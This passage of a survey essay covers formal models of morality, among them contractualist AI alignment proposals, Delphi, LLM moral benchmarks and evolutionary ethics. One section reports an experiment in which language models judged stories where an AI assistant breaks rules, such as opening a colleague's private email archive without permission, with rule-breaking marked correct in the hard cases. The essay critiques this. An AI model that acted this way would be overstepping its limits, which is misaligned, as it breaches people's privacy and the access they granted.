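Suppose you are 60% sure that she likes sharing. You then remember that she offered you a granola bar last week. You think someone who likes sharing would do that half the time, and someone who doesn't would do it 10% of the time. The probability that she likes sharing rises to (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 88%. If people who like sharing would always agree, you may now take one under the clause. A fixed program could contain the same threshold, but a probabilistic program also specifies how evidence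 should change the answer.

A probabilistic program seems to model ordinary agreements better than fixed code does, and it can represent terms that people leave vague on purpose, as they do in incomplete contracts. It can handle uncertainty about the possibilities it includes, but it can't assign a probability to one that nobody put in, so it doesn't remove open texture. One suggestion in the commentary is to use a language model to translate written rules into such programs. The language model might also add missing possibilities when a new case comes up, but much of the moral judgment would then take place in the translation.

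### Steering a language model

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should also choose between cheap rules and costly imagined negotiations. They suggest picking the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

Suppose following a rule gives an expected product of 40 at a cost of 1, and imagining a negotiation gives 50 at a cost of 15. The rule is better, by 39 to 35. But if we measure one person's gains in units half as large, the products double to 80 and 100, and the negotiation is better, by 85 to 79, even though the situation is the same. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the choice of units, but this formula does, because it subtracts a cost from the product. Using the logarithm of the product would solve the problem.

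Their experiment used instructions instead of this formula. They gave four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, 240 stories in which an AI assistant could break a rule. In the 120 easy cases, breaking it would do serious harm for a small benefit. In the 120 hard cases, it would do little harm and benefit everyone. In one hard case, the assistant needs a work email from the private archive of a colleague who can't be reached. Without the email, the team could lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security, including hers.

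| Instructions | Easy cases | Hard cases | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Nearly perfect | Less accurate | Very little |
| Apply simple rules | Nearly perfect | Poor | Little |
| Imagine a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | Mostly accurate | In between |

The experiment shows that instructions can change how a language model reasons and how much computation it uses, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers were right. Levine and colleagues decided which answers were correct according to what would benefit everyone. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one, so a program that only compared the size of the benefit with the size of the harm could have scored perfectly. The instructions for negotiation also told the models to ignore prior assumptions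 about rights, so a model that followed them was likely to reach the answers marked correct.

The email case also shows a gap in the theory. The colleague would probably agree if asked about this one occasion, and the instructions told the models to assume their answer would set no precedent. But if every assistant felt free to open private archives whenever it expected the owner to approve, many people would object. Virtual bargaining and universalisation are both meant to approximate what people would agree to, but here they seem to support opposite actions.

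### An argument about a cigarette

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, use logic to formalise a different kind of contractualism, Scanlon's. In his theory, an action is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Individuals can object only on their own behalf, and many weak objections don't add up to a strong one.

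Their example is a home assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's partner is now talking to it, and it has to decide whether to tell. Each person has a number for how strongly the information affects each value:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The program ignores any number below 2, then builds arguments from the rest:

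1. The information is about the smoker, who wouldn't be the one receiving it, so the smoker has a privacy objection of strength 3 to telling.
2. The partner would receive the information and could make better-informed choices, which is a reason of strength 2 for telling.
3. Since 3 is greater than 2, the assistant keeps the secret.

If the smoker had consented, another rule would cancel the privacy objection, and the assistant would tell. If both reasons had a strength of 2, each would defeat the other and the program would reach no verdict. One smoker's reason of strength 3 would still defeat a hundred partners' reasons of strength 2.

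Anyone can see why the program reached its verdict, and it never adds up different people's complaints. But the numbers that determine the verdict measure how strongly each person feels, so a partner who raised their own number from 2 to 4 would win. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the system this way, and say they have not yet shown how the strength of an argument relates to reasonable rejection. This gap is serious, because Scanlon's test depends on whether an objection is reasonable, and people can feel strongly about unreasonable ones. They also didn't compare the program's verdicts with anyone's judgments, so the framework shows how one might formalise a contractualist theory, but not whether people think that way.

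### Judgments outside the models

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why people condemn consensual incest or the eating of certain foods, or why they admire courage and prudence in someone whose conduct affects nobody else. They attribute parents' sense of duty toward their children to kin selection, because an infant has almost no bargaining power. They also leave open who takes part in the imagined negotiation, such as whether children get a say when their parents decide who will pick them up.

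The model also doesn't account for differences between people. In the war study, 367 participants, or 21%, gave the same extreme answer to all 21 scenarios both times. The formula for the average participant describes none of them. Fitting a separate formula to each person wouldn't explain why one person will never bomb civilians and another always will.

Each successful model also covers a narrow set of cases. The formula for civilians and soldiers makes no prediction about fishing hooks, and universalisation doesn't determine how much money the neighbour should get. Resource-rational contractualism connects such cases, but it doesn't yet predict precisely which method a particular person will use. To test it, researchers could ask the same people about hooks, houses and wars, fit one model to half of their answers, and use it to predict the rest. They could then repeat the questions a month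 later. If people's first answers predicted their later ones much better than the model did, the model would be missing something systematic about how they judge.

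## Can moral concepts be learned from examples instead of written down?

Most of the models described so far began with someone deciding what matters, such as consent or the number of lives saved. With machine learning, researchers can skip that step. They collect descriptions of situations together with people's judgments of them, and train a model to predict the judgments from the descriptions. The model can then apply a word like "cruel" to new cases without anyone having defined it.

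*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual procedure. For a situation s, the model gives each possible judgment j a probability p(j | s). Each training example pairs a situation with a judgment someone made about it, and the penalty for that example is −log p(j | s). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total penalty. If someone has judged that leaving a dog in a hot car is cruel, and the model gives that judgment a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. If the model gives it 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. After many small adjustments, the model gives high probabilities to the judgments people would make, at least in cases like those in the training data.

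### Delphi

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with 11 billion weights on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans. On new examples, Delphi's answers matched the human ones 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which was given no examples. Delphi often handled context well. It judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

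Delphi's failures became just as well known. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Other answers approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but described spending $15 billion as wasteful. Jiang and colleagues later tested about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have" the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. The model had apparently learned both how the world treats poor people and how Americans think it should treat them, and the wording affected which one its answers reflected.

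Talat and colleagues object that even a model that learned p(j | s) perfectly would only reproduce what a particular group of people would have said at a particular time. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi describes its participants' views, and they don't endorse those views as correct. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that outputs "it's wrong" makes a normative judgment, whatever its designers intended. How people use the answer seems to matter more than the designers' intentions, because a researcher can treat "it's wrong" as a prediction about Americans, but someone who asks Delphi what to do will take it as advice.

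### How language models do now

Today's general-purpose language models learn moral words less directly. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text and then on feedback about their answers. How well they seem to handle moral questions depends heavily on the test.

One demanding test is MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025). For each moral dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric listing the points a good analysis should cover. The models' analyses earned only about 60% to 75% of the available credit. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair because a good answer doesn't have to mention everything relevant, so they had models write rubrics instead. On 100 cases, rubrics by three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the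 benchmark's own requirement to be general, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

These results are strong evidence that language models can list morally relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they weigh those considerations well. A model with only 3 billion weights captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content, nearly as much as the leading models, but its own analyses of the cases scored 54.4%. This suggests that writing a rubric is probably much easier than judging a case.

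Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested more directly how models weigh values against each other. They showed five models pairs of short stories in which someone violated different values, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which violation was worse. If a model rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the three fits its choices. Testing each model at six levels of severity, with the stories in both orders, gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking fitted the answer the model favoured in every pair. In only 8 did the model choose its favoured answer at least 90% of the time. Swapping which story came first changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

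Averaging can hide this kind of instability. In the following made-up example, the percentages are how often a model picks the first option as worse:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Each set is circular, but the averages rank A worst, then B, then C. Similarly, when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers in the study, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, as most people rank them. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate sets.

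The study's result is limited to quick answers, because the researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the first word, before the model could reason. Models that reason first can reach different conclusions. People are also sensitive to the order of options. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

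### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

The standard for grasping a moral concept is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. A weaker standard is enough for formalisation. The model has to apply the concept to the right cases, and do so because of the features that make the concept apply.

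Matching human verdicts is poor evidence that a model has learned a moral concept. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence, 52 of which compared the models' judgments with some reference answer. Almost all used short descriptions in which the experimenter had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which the survey likens to "doing 99% of the work" for the model. For example, the description "A man reads his partner's messages without permission" already mentions the lack of permission, whereas an assistant sorting through a week of someone's email would have to notice that permission was an issue at all.

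A model can also be right for the wrong reason. One that labelled every sentence containing "steal" as wrong would usually be correct, but it would mislabel "stealing a glance". Asking the model to explain its verdict only partly helps, because the explanation may not have influenced the verdict, and none of the 69 papers checked whether it did. Nearly all of them also used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data.

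A percentage score also treats all mistakes alike. Anderson and Anderson tested their program by counting how often ethicists agreed with it. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan objects that even 99% agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included something horrific.

On contested questions, it is unclear what the model should agree with. Snoswell and colleagues note that combining reasonable people's judgments can produce an inconsistent result. If one person ranks three wrongs A, B, C from worst to least bad, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three think A is worse than B, two think B is worse than C, and two think C is worse than A. A model that matched the majority on every pair would therefore fail the test for a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues allowed for this by also testing whether a mixture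 of rankings could explain the models' choices, but only 13 of the 60 sets passed.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model keeps its verdicts within a reasonable range, treats similar cases alike, can justify its answers, and makes reasonable mistakes. Someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

LaCroix and Luccioni go further in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), arguing that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Philosophers invented trolley cases to bring out differences between theories, so treating one answer as correct misuses them. LaCroix and Luccioni add that such a benchmark assumes that objective moral truths exist. They recommend talking about values instead, so that researchers have to say whose values they are measuring. This is good advice for trolley cases, but "impossible" seems too strong for clear cases. If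 a model approves of genocide because it creates jobs, marking that answer wrong is useful whether we call the test a measure of ethics or of values.

### Fixed, free and learned meanings

Arvan also argues that there is no safe way to give a machine's moral words their meaning. Suppose programmers fix the meaning in advance. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, and the programmers might interpret this as a ban on using physical force against anyone who isn't already using it. A robot with this rule could not drag someone off a collapsing bridge. The programmers could add an exception, but people don't agree on what all the exceptions should be.

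If the machine may instead choose between interpretations, it could abuse this freedom as people do. For example, someone who watches an enemy drown can say that he didn't kill him but only failed to help. A third option is to let the machine learn meanings from human behaviour, but then it will probably learn human faults too. Arvan gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist messages within 24 hours.

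Arvan published this in 2018, and it fits current language models less well. These models have learned from text in which people condemn cruelty as well as text that is cruel, and developers then train them to favour some answers over others. This makes crude imitation less of a worry, but human disagreement still matters because someone has to decide which answers to reward.

His own solution is to build machines that imagine possible pasts and futures from different people's points of view. The machines would try to stay within the partly vague and changing range of meanings that the moral community has publicly negotiated. This proposal resembles the imagined negotiations that Levine and colleagues tested as instructions for language models. It does not specify who belongs to the community, which matters a great deal for questions such as abortion or the treatment of animals.

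### Learners without a human upbringing

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, raises an objection that applies to any neural network that learns morality from examples. He draws on a point McDowell takes from Wittgenstein, that any finite set of examples can be continued in endlessly many ways. People continue moral examples in similar ways because they share a "form of life". They have similar bodies and feelings, and they grew up with others who corrected them through tone of voice and questions like "How would you feel?" A neural network has neither the biology nor the upbringing, so Graff sees no reason to expect it to continue the examples as we would.

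In one thought experiment, a care robot looks after a forgetful patient who must avoid gluten. From its training examples, the robot correctly learns to step in when the patient orders bread. A person would understand that the point is to prevent harm from gluten, but the robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread. When gluten-free bread goes on sale, the robot stops the patient from buying that too. Image classifiers make comparable mistakes. A change to a photograph that people would hardly notice can switch the label from "panda" to "gibbon".

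The objection is strongest against a network that receives only labels such as "wrong". Language models have also learned from explanations, apologies, arguments and stories, which contain much of what Graff thinks labels leave out. One could tell a robot that runs on a language model that this bread contains no gluten. The rubrics that Zhu and Lazar collected show that models can identify many of the considerations that philosophers think relevant, without sharing human biology. However, models are also sensitive to the order of the options and to irrelevant emotional details, as one would expect if they sometimes generalise from the wrong features. People make some of the same mistakes, so this evidence doesn't show that the problem is the lack of a human upbringing.

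Graff concedes that a learning system could act as well as good people do, or better. His main claim is that we couldn't reliably know this in advance. If a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that it makes such mistakes in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. But this holds only if future cases come from the same mix, and new products and technologies change the mix.

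Graff says that with people, we also rely on the reasons they give and how they give them. Language models give fluent reasons, but these are weaker evidence of understanding when nobody has checked whether the reasons produced the verdict. His conclusion therefore seems right about unfamiliar, high-stakes situations but too pessimistic about familiar ones. He allows machines a role in narrow, impersonal tasks such as sorting patients after a disaster, though he expects fixed rules to work better there than learning.

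A related objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man whose father is in a coma. If treatment stops, the father's organs could save three people. The son asks an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral thought, because a moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it, whereas there would be nothing wrong with using an app to calculate compound interest. This is a good reason not to hand moral decisions over to an app, but it doesn't show that the app misapplies "right" and "wrong", so it is no objection to learning the concepts from examples.

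### What developers write down

Developers now combine learning with written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept some firm limits but dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

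Anthropic made a similar choice in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The document acknowledges that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but says that they often fail in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping anyone make weapons capable of mass killing. The constitution also says that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense.

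Both companies rely on fixed rules for a few dangerous cases and on learned meanings for the rest. This division makes sense given the model by Lie-Panis and colleagues, in which people ignore excuses they can't check. Someone who asks for help with a nerve agent may claim to be a researcher, and a language model usually can't tell whether that is true.

Neither document explicates its moral words in Carnap's sense. Both leave "care" and "harm" as vague as they are in conversation, and how a model applies them depends on its training.

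### An exact function that nobody can read

In one sense, a trained network formalises a moral concept. Its weights are fixed once training ends, and a fixed calculation turns any text into a probability for each answer. If we count the most probable answer as the verdict, every description the network can process gets a verdict, including descriptions of borderline cases. The network is also a finite rule, so its success with new cases is some evidence that moral words follow a pattern a finite learner can pick up.

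But the function applies to descriptions of situations rather than to the situations themselves, as a moral concept does. If swapping the order of two options changes the verdict, the model has given two answers about the same situation. We could fix that fault by running both orders and averaging the results, but there are countless other ways to reword a description, and some of them may change the verdict too. The function also changes whenever a developer retrains the model or gives it new instructions, so "the model's concept of cruelty" means little unless one specifies the version and the instructions.

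A network also has mixed results on Carnap's tests. Delphi's judgments were fairly similar to ordinary usage, at least among the people who supplied its examples. It was fruitful in a practical way, since Jiang and colleagues could adapt it to detect hate speech. With 11 billion weights, it isn't simple. It is only partly exact. Its calculation is explicit, but no individual weight stands for anything like consent or suffering, so the calculation doesn't connect a moral word to concepts we already understand. A trained network is therefore a formal model of how people use a moral word, but not an explication of it.

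An ethicist who disagrees with a verdict can challenge a particular clause of Anderson and Anderson's principle, but with a network she can only collect more examples and retrain it, without knowing what else will change. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi opaque and tried to make it easier to inspect by adding a second system that breaks a situation into parts, applies ten written moral rules alongside Delphi's own judgments of the parts, and looks for the verdict with the fewest contradictions. People can read the rules and see where the contradictions are, but Delphi's judgments of the parts remain unexplained.

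A network can still help people who want a definition they can read. Suppose a philosopher proposes that an act is cruel if it causes suffering for no good reason. She could have a language model apply the word "cruel" to 10,000 cases, have people apply her definition to the same cases, and study those where the answers differ. She would have to decide which of these were the model's mistakes and which were counterexamples to her definition, but she would find them much faster than by thinking up cases herself.

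## Does the origin of moral concepts tell us which formal version is right?

Several formal versions of a moral concept can fit ordinary usage about equally well. Stern Judging and Simple Standing both resemble ordinary blame, and calibration and equal error rates both resemble ordinary fairness. More examples of usage won't decide between two versions if people use the concept in both ways. But if these concepts spread because they helped people cooperate, one could choose the version that best helps people cooperate.

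Ana and Ben's $210 shows how such a test might work. Alone, Ana would have made $50 and Ben $130, so either of them has a reason to leave if a rule gives them less than that.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Do both gain by staying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide everything by hours | $140 | $70 | No |
| Divide everything equally | $105 | $105 | No |
| Divide only the $30 surplus equally | $65 | $145 | Yes |
| Divide only the surplus by hours | $70 | $140 | Yes |

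The test excludes two rules but doesn't distinguish between the others. Which rules it excludes also depends on what other norms are in force. If the neighbours would shun Ben for leaving, and being shunned would be worse for him than losing $60, he would stay even for $70. Punishment can stabilise almost any rule, so whether a rule keeps people cooperating is a weaker test than it first appears.

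### Ethics as a tool

Philip Kitcher makes the fullest case for judging ethics by its function in his 2011 book *The Ethical Project*. He argues that our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about each other, but too unreliably to prevent constant friction. They developed ethics to deal with these failures of altruism. Kitcher therefore sees ethics as a social technology, and a change in ethics as progress if it helps ethics do this job better. His account needs no moral facts independent of this process. Roughly, he counts a moral claim as true if people would keep it through all further progress.

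Kitcher accepts that ethics has since acquired other functions, and that these can conflict. The comparison with technology is less helpful when they do. Anyone can see whether a granary keeps grain dry, but if one code prevents more quarrels and another leaves people freer to live as they like, someone has to decide which matters more. Kitcher would have people decide this through discussion, with each person taking everyone's wishes into account. The original function then only helps to explain what they should discuss, not which code they should choose.

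In a 2017 article, Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue that some moral claims are true in a more ordinary sense. On their view, moral thinking partly tracks facts about which practices support or undermine cooperation, and people with accurate beliefs about these facts do better in their dealings with others. A formal version of "trustworthy" could then be wrong because it misrepresents such facts. They call this only a partial vindication of morality, because moral thinking also has other sources.

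The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applies a similar test to formal models. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers 2022) describes ethics as evolved cultural knowledge that shows people how to be trustworthy and recognise trustworthiness in others. Trust lets people cooperate, and cooperation brings in resources that help a society thrive. In a shorter essay, *AI and Society*, Kuipers points out that players who count only their own gains in a prisoner's dilemma will both refuse to cooperate. He would add a reward for being trustworthy and a penalty for betraying a partner. These can make cooperation the better choice, as can the prospect of losing goodwill, but Kuipers admits that the result depends on choosing suitable values for the payoffs.

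He concludes that a model must be incorrect if people who maximise their own payoff within it all end up worse off. That seems too strong, because the payoffs might accurately describe two strangers who don't care about being trustworthy. He argues more convincingly that people or AI systems that act on the simpler model will exploit their partners and make others less willing to trust anyone. This is a good reason not to use the model as a guide to action, even where it predicts behaviour correctly.

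### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. An argument from function can easily do this:

1. Norms of fair division spread because they kept people cooperating.
2. Dividing the surplus equally would keep Ana and Ben cooperating.
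3. So Ana ought to accept an equal division of the surplus.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false. The argument would be valid if we added the premise that people ought to accept whatever keeps them cooperating, but that is a moral claim that needs its own defence. It would also make the first premise unnecessary, because the conclusion would follow even if fairness norms had spread for some other reason.

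The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many traits that probably evolved through natural selection are not worth imitating, such as the tendency in a number of species to kill stepchildren. If humans turned out to have a similar tendency for similar reasons, that would not be a reason to act on it.

Oliver Scott Curry argued in a 2006 article that none of the usual versions of this objection defeats the kind of evolutionary ethics he favours. He starts from Hume's own view that values come from human desires, and moral values from desires for the common good. Evolutionary theory then explains why people have these desires. His argument doesn't derive "ought" from facts about selection alone, because it also relies on what people want. If Ana and Ben both want to keep the stall, they ought to choose a rule that makes neither of them better off alone.

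Such advice is useful, but it gives Ana no reason to follow it if she would rather close the stall than accept $65. It also leaves open which desires should count. People probably evolved to want status and to favour their relatives as well as to want the common good, so the desire for the common good can't take priority just because it evolved.

### Does evolution undermine moral belief?

Hume's point leaves the support for moral beliefs unchanged. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street argued in separate works in 2006 that evolution can weaken it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example inspired by Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding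 it.

Joyce compares the evolution of morality to a pill that makes people believe something whether or not it is true. Suppose natural selection gave people concepts such as guilt and fairness because they helped people reproduce, and ordinary psychology and social history explain the beliefs people then formed. We could then explain every moral belief without assuming that any is true. We explain past beliefs about witches this way, and see no reason to think witches existed. Joyce concludes that we have no moral knowledge, although some moral beliefs might happen to be true.

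Street argues against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. She asks realists how such truths are related to the natural selection that shaped our values. If they are unrelated, it would be a coincidence for our moral beliefs to be true. If realists say that selection favoured people who grasped the truth, they are making a scientific claim. That claim is poor because people who believed they must look after their children would have left more descendants whether or not the belief was true.

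An example from Charles Darwin illustrates the worry. He wrote that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher in such a society could define this duty exactly and prove that it kept the society running.

Street rejects moral realism but holds that people can still have moral knowledge. She favours constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on people's evaluative attitudes, much as facts about etiquette do. The right formal version of "fair" would then be the one that best fits what people would accept after reflection. How well it supports cooperation would matter to the extent that they care about cooperation.

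Realists have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can understand quantum field theory, although natural selection never favoured anyone for doing so. They got there by training general abilities, and they might have done the same in ethics. Someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong can cite the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If those are what make it wrong, she holds the belief because she has recognised the truth. Joyce's claim that we can explain all moral beliefs without moral truths therefore assumes what realists deny.

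This reply shows that realism is compatible with evolution, but it is a weaker reason to trust moral reflection. Experiments can contradict physicists' expectations, whereas moral arguments usually rest on further moral intuitions, which selection may also have shaped.

The philosopher David Copp's reply matters most for choosing a formal version, because he defines moral truth partly in terms of function. In his theory, moral truths concern the codes that would best enable societies to meet their needs, including survival, stable cooperation and peaceful relations with other societies. Evolution would then tend to give people roughly true moral beliefs, because it favoured beliefs that promoted stability and cooperation. Street objects that Copp finds this theory plausible because he has an evolved mind, so its agreement with our moral beliefs is not an independent check. David Enoch's reply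 faces the same difficulty. He assumes that survival is good, which would make many beliefs that promote survival true, but selection would have led us to think survival good whether or not it is.

Copp's theory is at least coherent. If moral truths are about the needs of societies, evolved moral beliefs are fair evidence of those truths. But anyone who doubts that moral truths are about those needs won't find the theory persuasive, and someone choosing between formal versions needs to know what moral truths are about.

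### Debunking only the other side

Some philosophers use debunking selectively to favour one theory over another. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection explains why people think they owe more to family and friends, and that this discredits the belief. They think the principle of promoting everyone's good impartially survives this challenge because reason supports it. In formal terms, this favours adding up everyone's gains with equal weights.

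The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that impartial concern could have a similar evolutionary explanation. Early humans mostly met members of their own small groups, so indiscriminate sympathy could have evolved because it would rarely have been wasted on outsiders. The utilitarian's concern for everyone might be an extension of that sympathy. If a possible evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits utilitarian beliefs as well as those of their opponents.

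The same ambiguity affects evolutionary models of fairness. André and colleagues showed how concern for reputation could lead people to the Nash bargaining solution. Someone who takes the function of fairness as a guide to which formula is right will count this in the formula's favour, while a debunker will say it explains why the formula would seem fair even if it weren't.

### When cooperation oppresses

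Suppose ten of a village's hundred households must do the dirtiest work for little pay and may not speak at meetings. They are still slightly better off than if they left, so they stay, and the arrangement lasts for centuries. It would pass a test that required only that people keep cooperating.

Kitcher would fault a code that ignores ten households' wishes, because he describes the function of morality as remedying failures of altruism, and such a code leaves one in place. Someone who described the function as preventing conflict would reach the opposite verdict. Evidence about early humans may not show which description is correct, because in a small band whose members could easily leave or make trouble, a code that prevented conflict would probably also have had to take account of most people's wishes.

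Theories based on agreement have a similar problem. Levine and colleagues note that bargaining theory assumes people are free to walk away, which excludes slavery and other coercion. But it still allows deals that one side is too desperate to refuse, such as terrible work for very low pay. Many people find such deals wrong, although Levine and colleagues add that many are also drawn to the view that any deal both sides accept is permissible.

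Cooperation can also harm outsiders. If ten raiders who trust one another each gain 3 and their ten victims each lose 5, the raiders have cooperated successfully but people as a whole are worse off by 20. Kuipers acknowledges that a strong and trusting society may still treat others badly, and he explains how trust can contribute to this. People use shared customs of dress and speech to identify members of their own society, whom they presume to be trustworthy, and this presumption encourages discrimination against everyone else.

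A defender of the functional view can say that we should count the victims too. That is a good correction, but it doesn't come from the history of moral norms. Darwin thought some norms spread because they helped groups defeat their neighbours. If so, defeating neighbours was part of what those norms did. The philosopher Allen Buchanan accepts that morality began as a way to secure cooperation, but argues that "some moralities are more than a collection of solutions to cooperation problems".

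Whether people could live by a more inclusive morality is a separate question. Some writers think evolution left us too tribal for that, but Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people evolved to respond flexibly, becoming more exclusive when outsiders seem to threaten them with violence, disease or competition, and more inclusive when they feel safe. They point to the abolition of the Atlantic slave trade and the growth of human rights as signs that morality can become more inclusive. If they are right, a definition of harm that covers outsiders is workable, but support for it could collapse when people feel threatened, or when politicians persuade them that they are in danger.

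### Those with nothing to offer

Bargaining doesn't protect those who have nothing to bargain with, such as future people and cows. Suppose the people alive now can use all the timber in a forest. Future people can offer them nothing for leaving some, so any agreement to leave timber would make the present generation worse off than having no agreement. No bargain would benefit both sides, and Nash's formula assigns future people nothing.

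Contractualists answer this in different ways. David Gauthier takes morality to consist of constraints that rational people would accept for mutual advantage. He largely accepts the result and places animals and the unborn outside morality in this sense.

Rawls's original position removes bargaining power, because nobody there knows their own place in society. We could extend this by also hiding which of four equally large generations people belong to. Suppose the value of timber to a generation is the square root of the amount it uses. If the first generation uses all 100 units, the average value is √100/4 = 2.5. If each generation uses 25 units, the average is √25 = 5, so the people choosing would want to share. But in Rawls's own version, they all know that they belong to the same generation, so they would gain nothing by saving for later ones. He therefore assumed at first that they care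 about their descendants, as heads of families do. Neither version includes animals among those choosing.

T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and he considers letting trustees object on behalf of creatures that can't speak for themselves. A trustee for hens could surely reject a principle that allows farmers to keep them in tiny cages. But we would first have to decide that hens, unlike bridges, should have trustees. The obvious reason to give them trustees is that they can suffer, and if that is the reason, their suffering matters before anyone has agreed on any principles.

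Kuipers offers a functional reason to care for people who can no longer contribute. Hunters and soldiers take risks for their community more readily if they trust it to support them after an injury. This is a good reason to care for injured hunters, but a community could keep the trust of its hunters and soldiers while neglecting people who have been unable to work since birth. Levine and colleagues suggest that belief in equal rights might come from general standards that people first worked out through agreement and then applied to everyone. That may be how the belief arose, but it doesn't explain why extending the standards was right.

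### Which values should AI systems follow?

The same dispute has arisen in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on suitable values. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, proposes using evolutionary psychology to define "human values" as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. He wants to give future AI systems a clear subject to investigate without first settling the questions that moral philosophers have debated for millennia. He doesn't claim that evolutionary psychology can already describe these preferences in detail.

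Dearnaley thinks evolved intuitions rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. Killing everyone is clearly wrong by these intuitions, but they are compatible with different balances between individual rights and group cohesion. Many exact rankings of outcomes would therefore be acceptable. This resembles supervaluation, which accepts a claim only if it is true under every acceptable way of making a concept exact. The method could rule out extinction, but would probably not rule out any of the proposals for dividing the jam money.

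Critics objected that human values conflict, that they include ambition and a desire to dominate, and that an evolutionary account of them would favour one's own tribe. Dearnaley replied that he means only the values that nearly everyone shares, and that in a world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. The second reply is sensible, but it relies on wanting to avoid extinction, not on how people evolved to treat strangers. He also accepts that some evolved preferences, such as a love of sugar, no longer serve us well. When no easy fix exists, he would have AI systems discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, so evolution supplies a starting point that reflection can revise.

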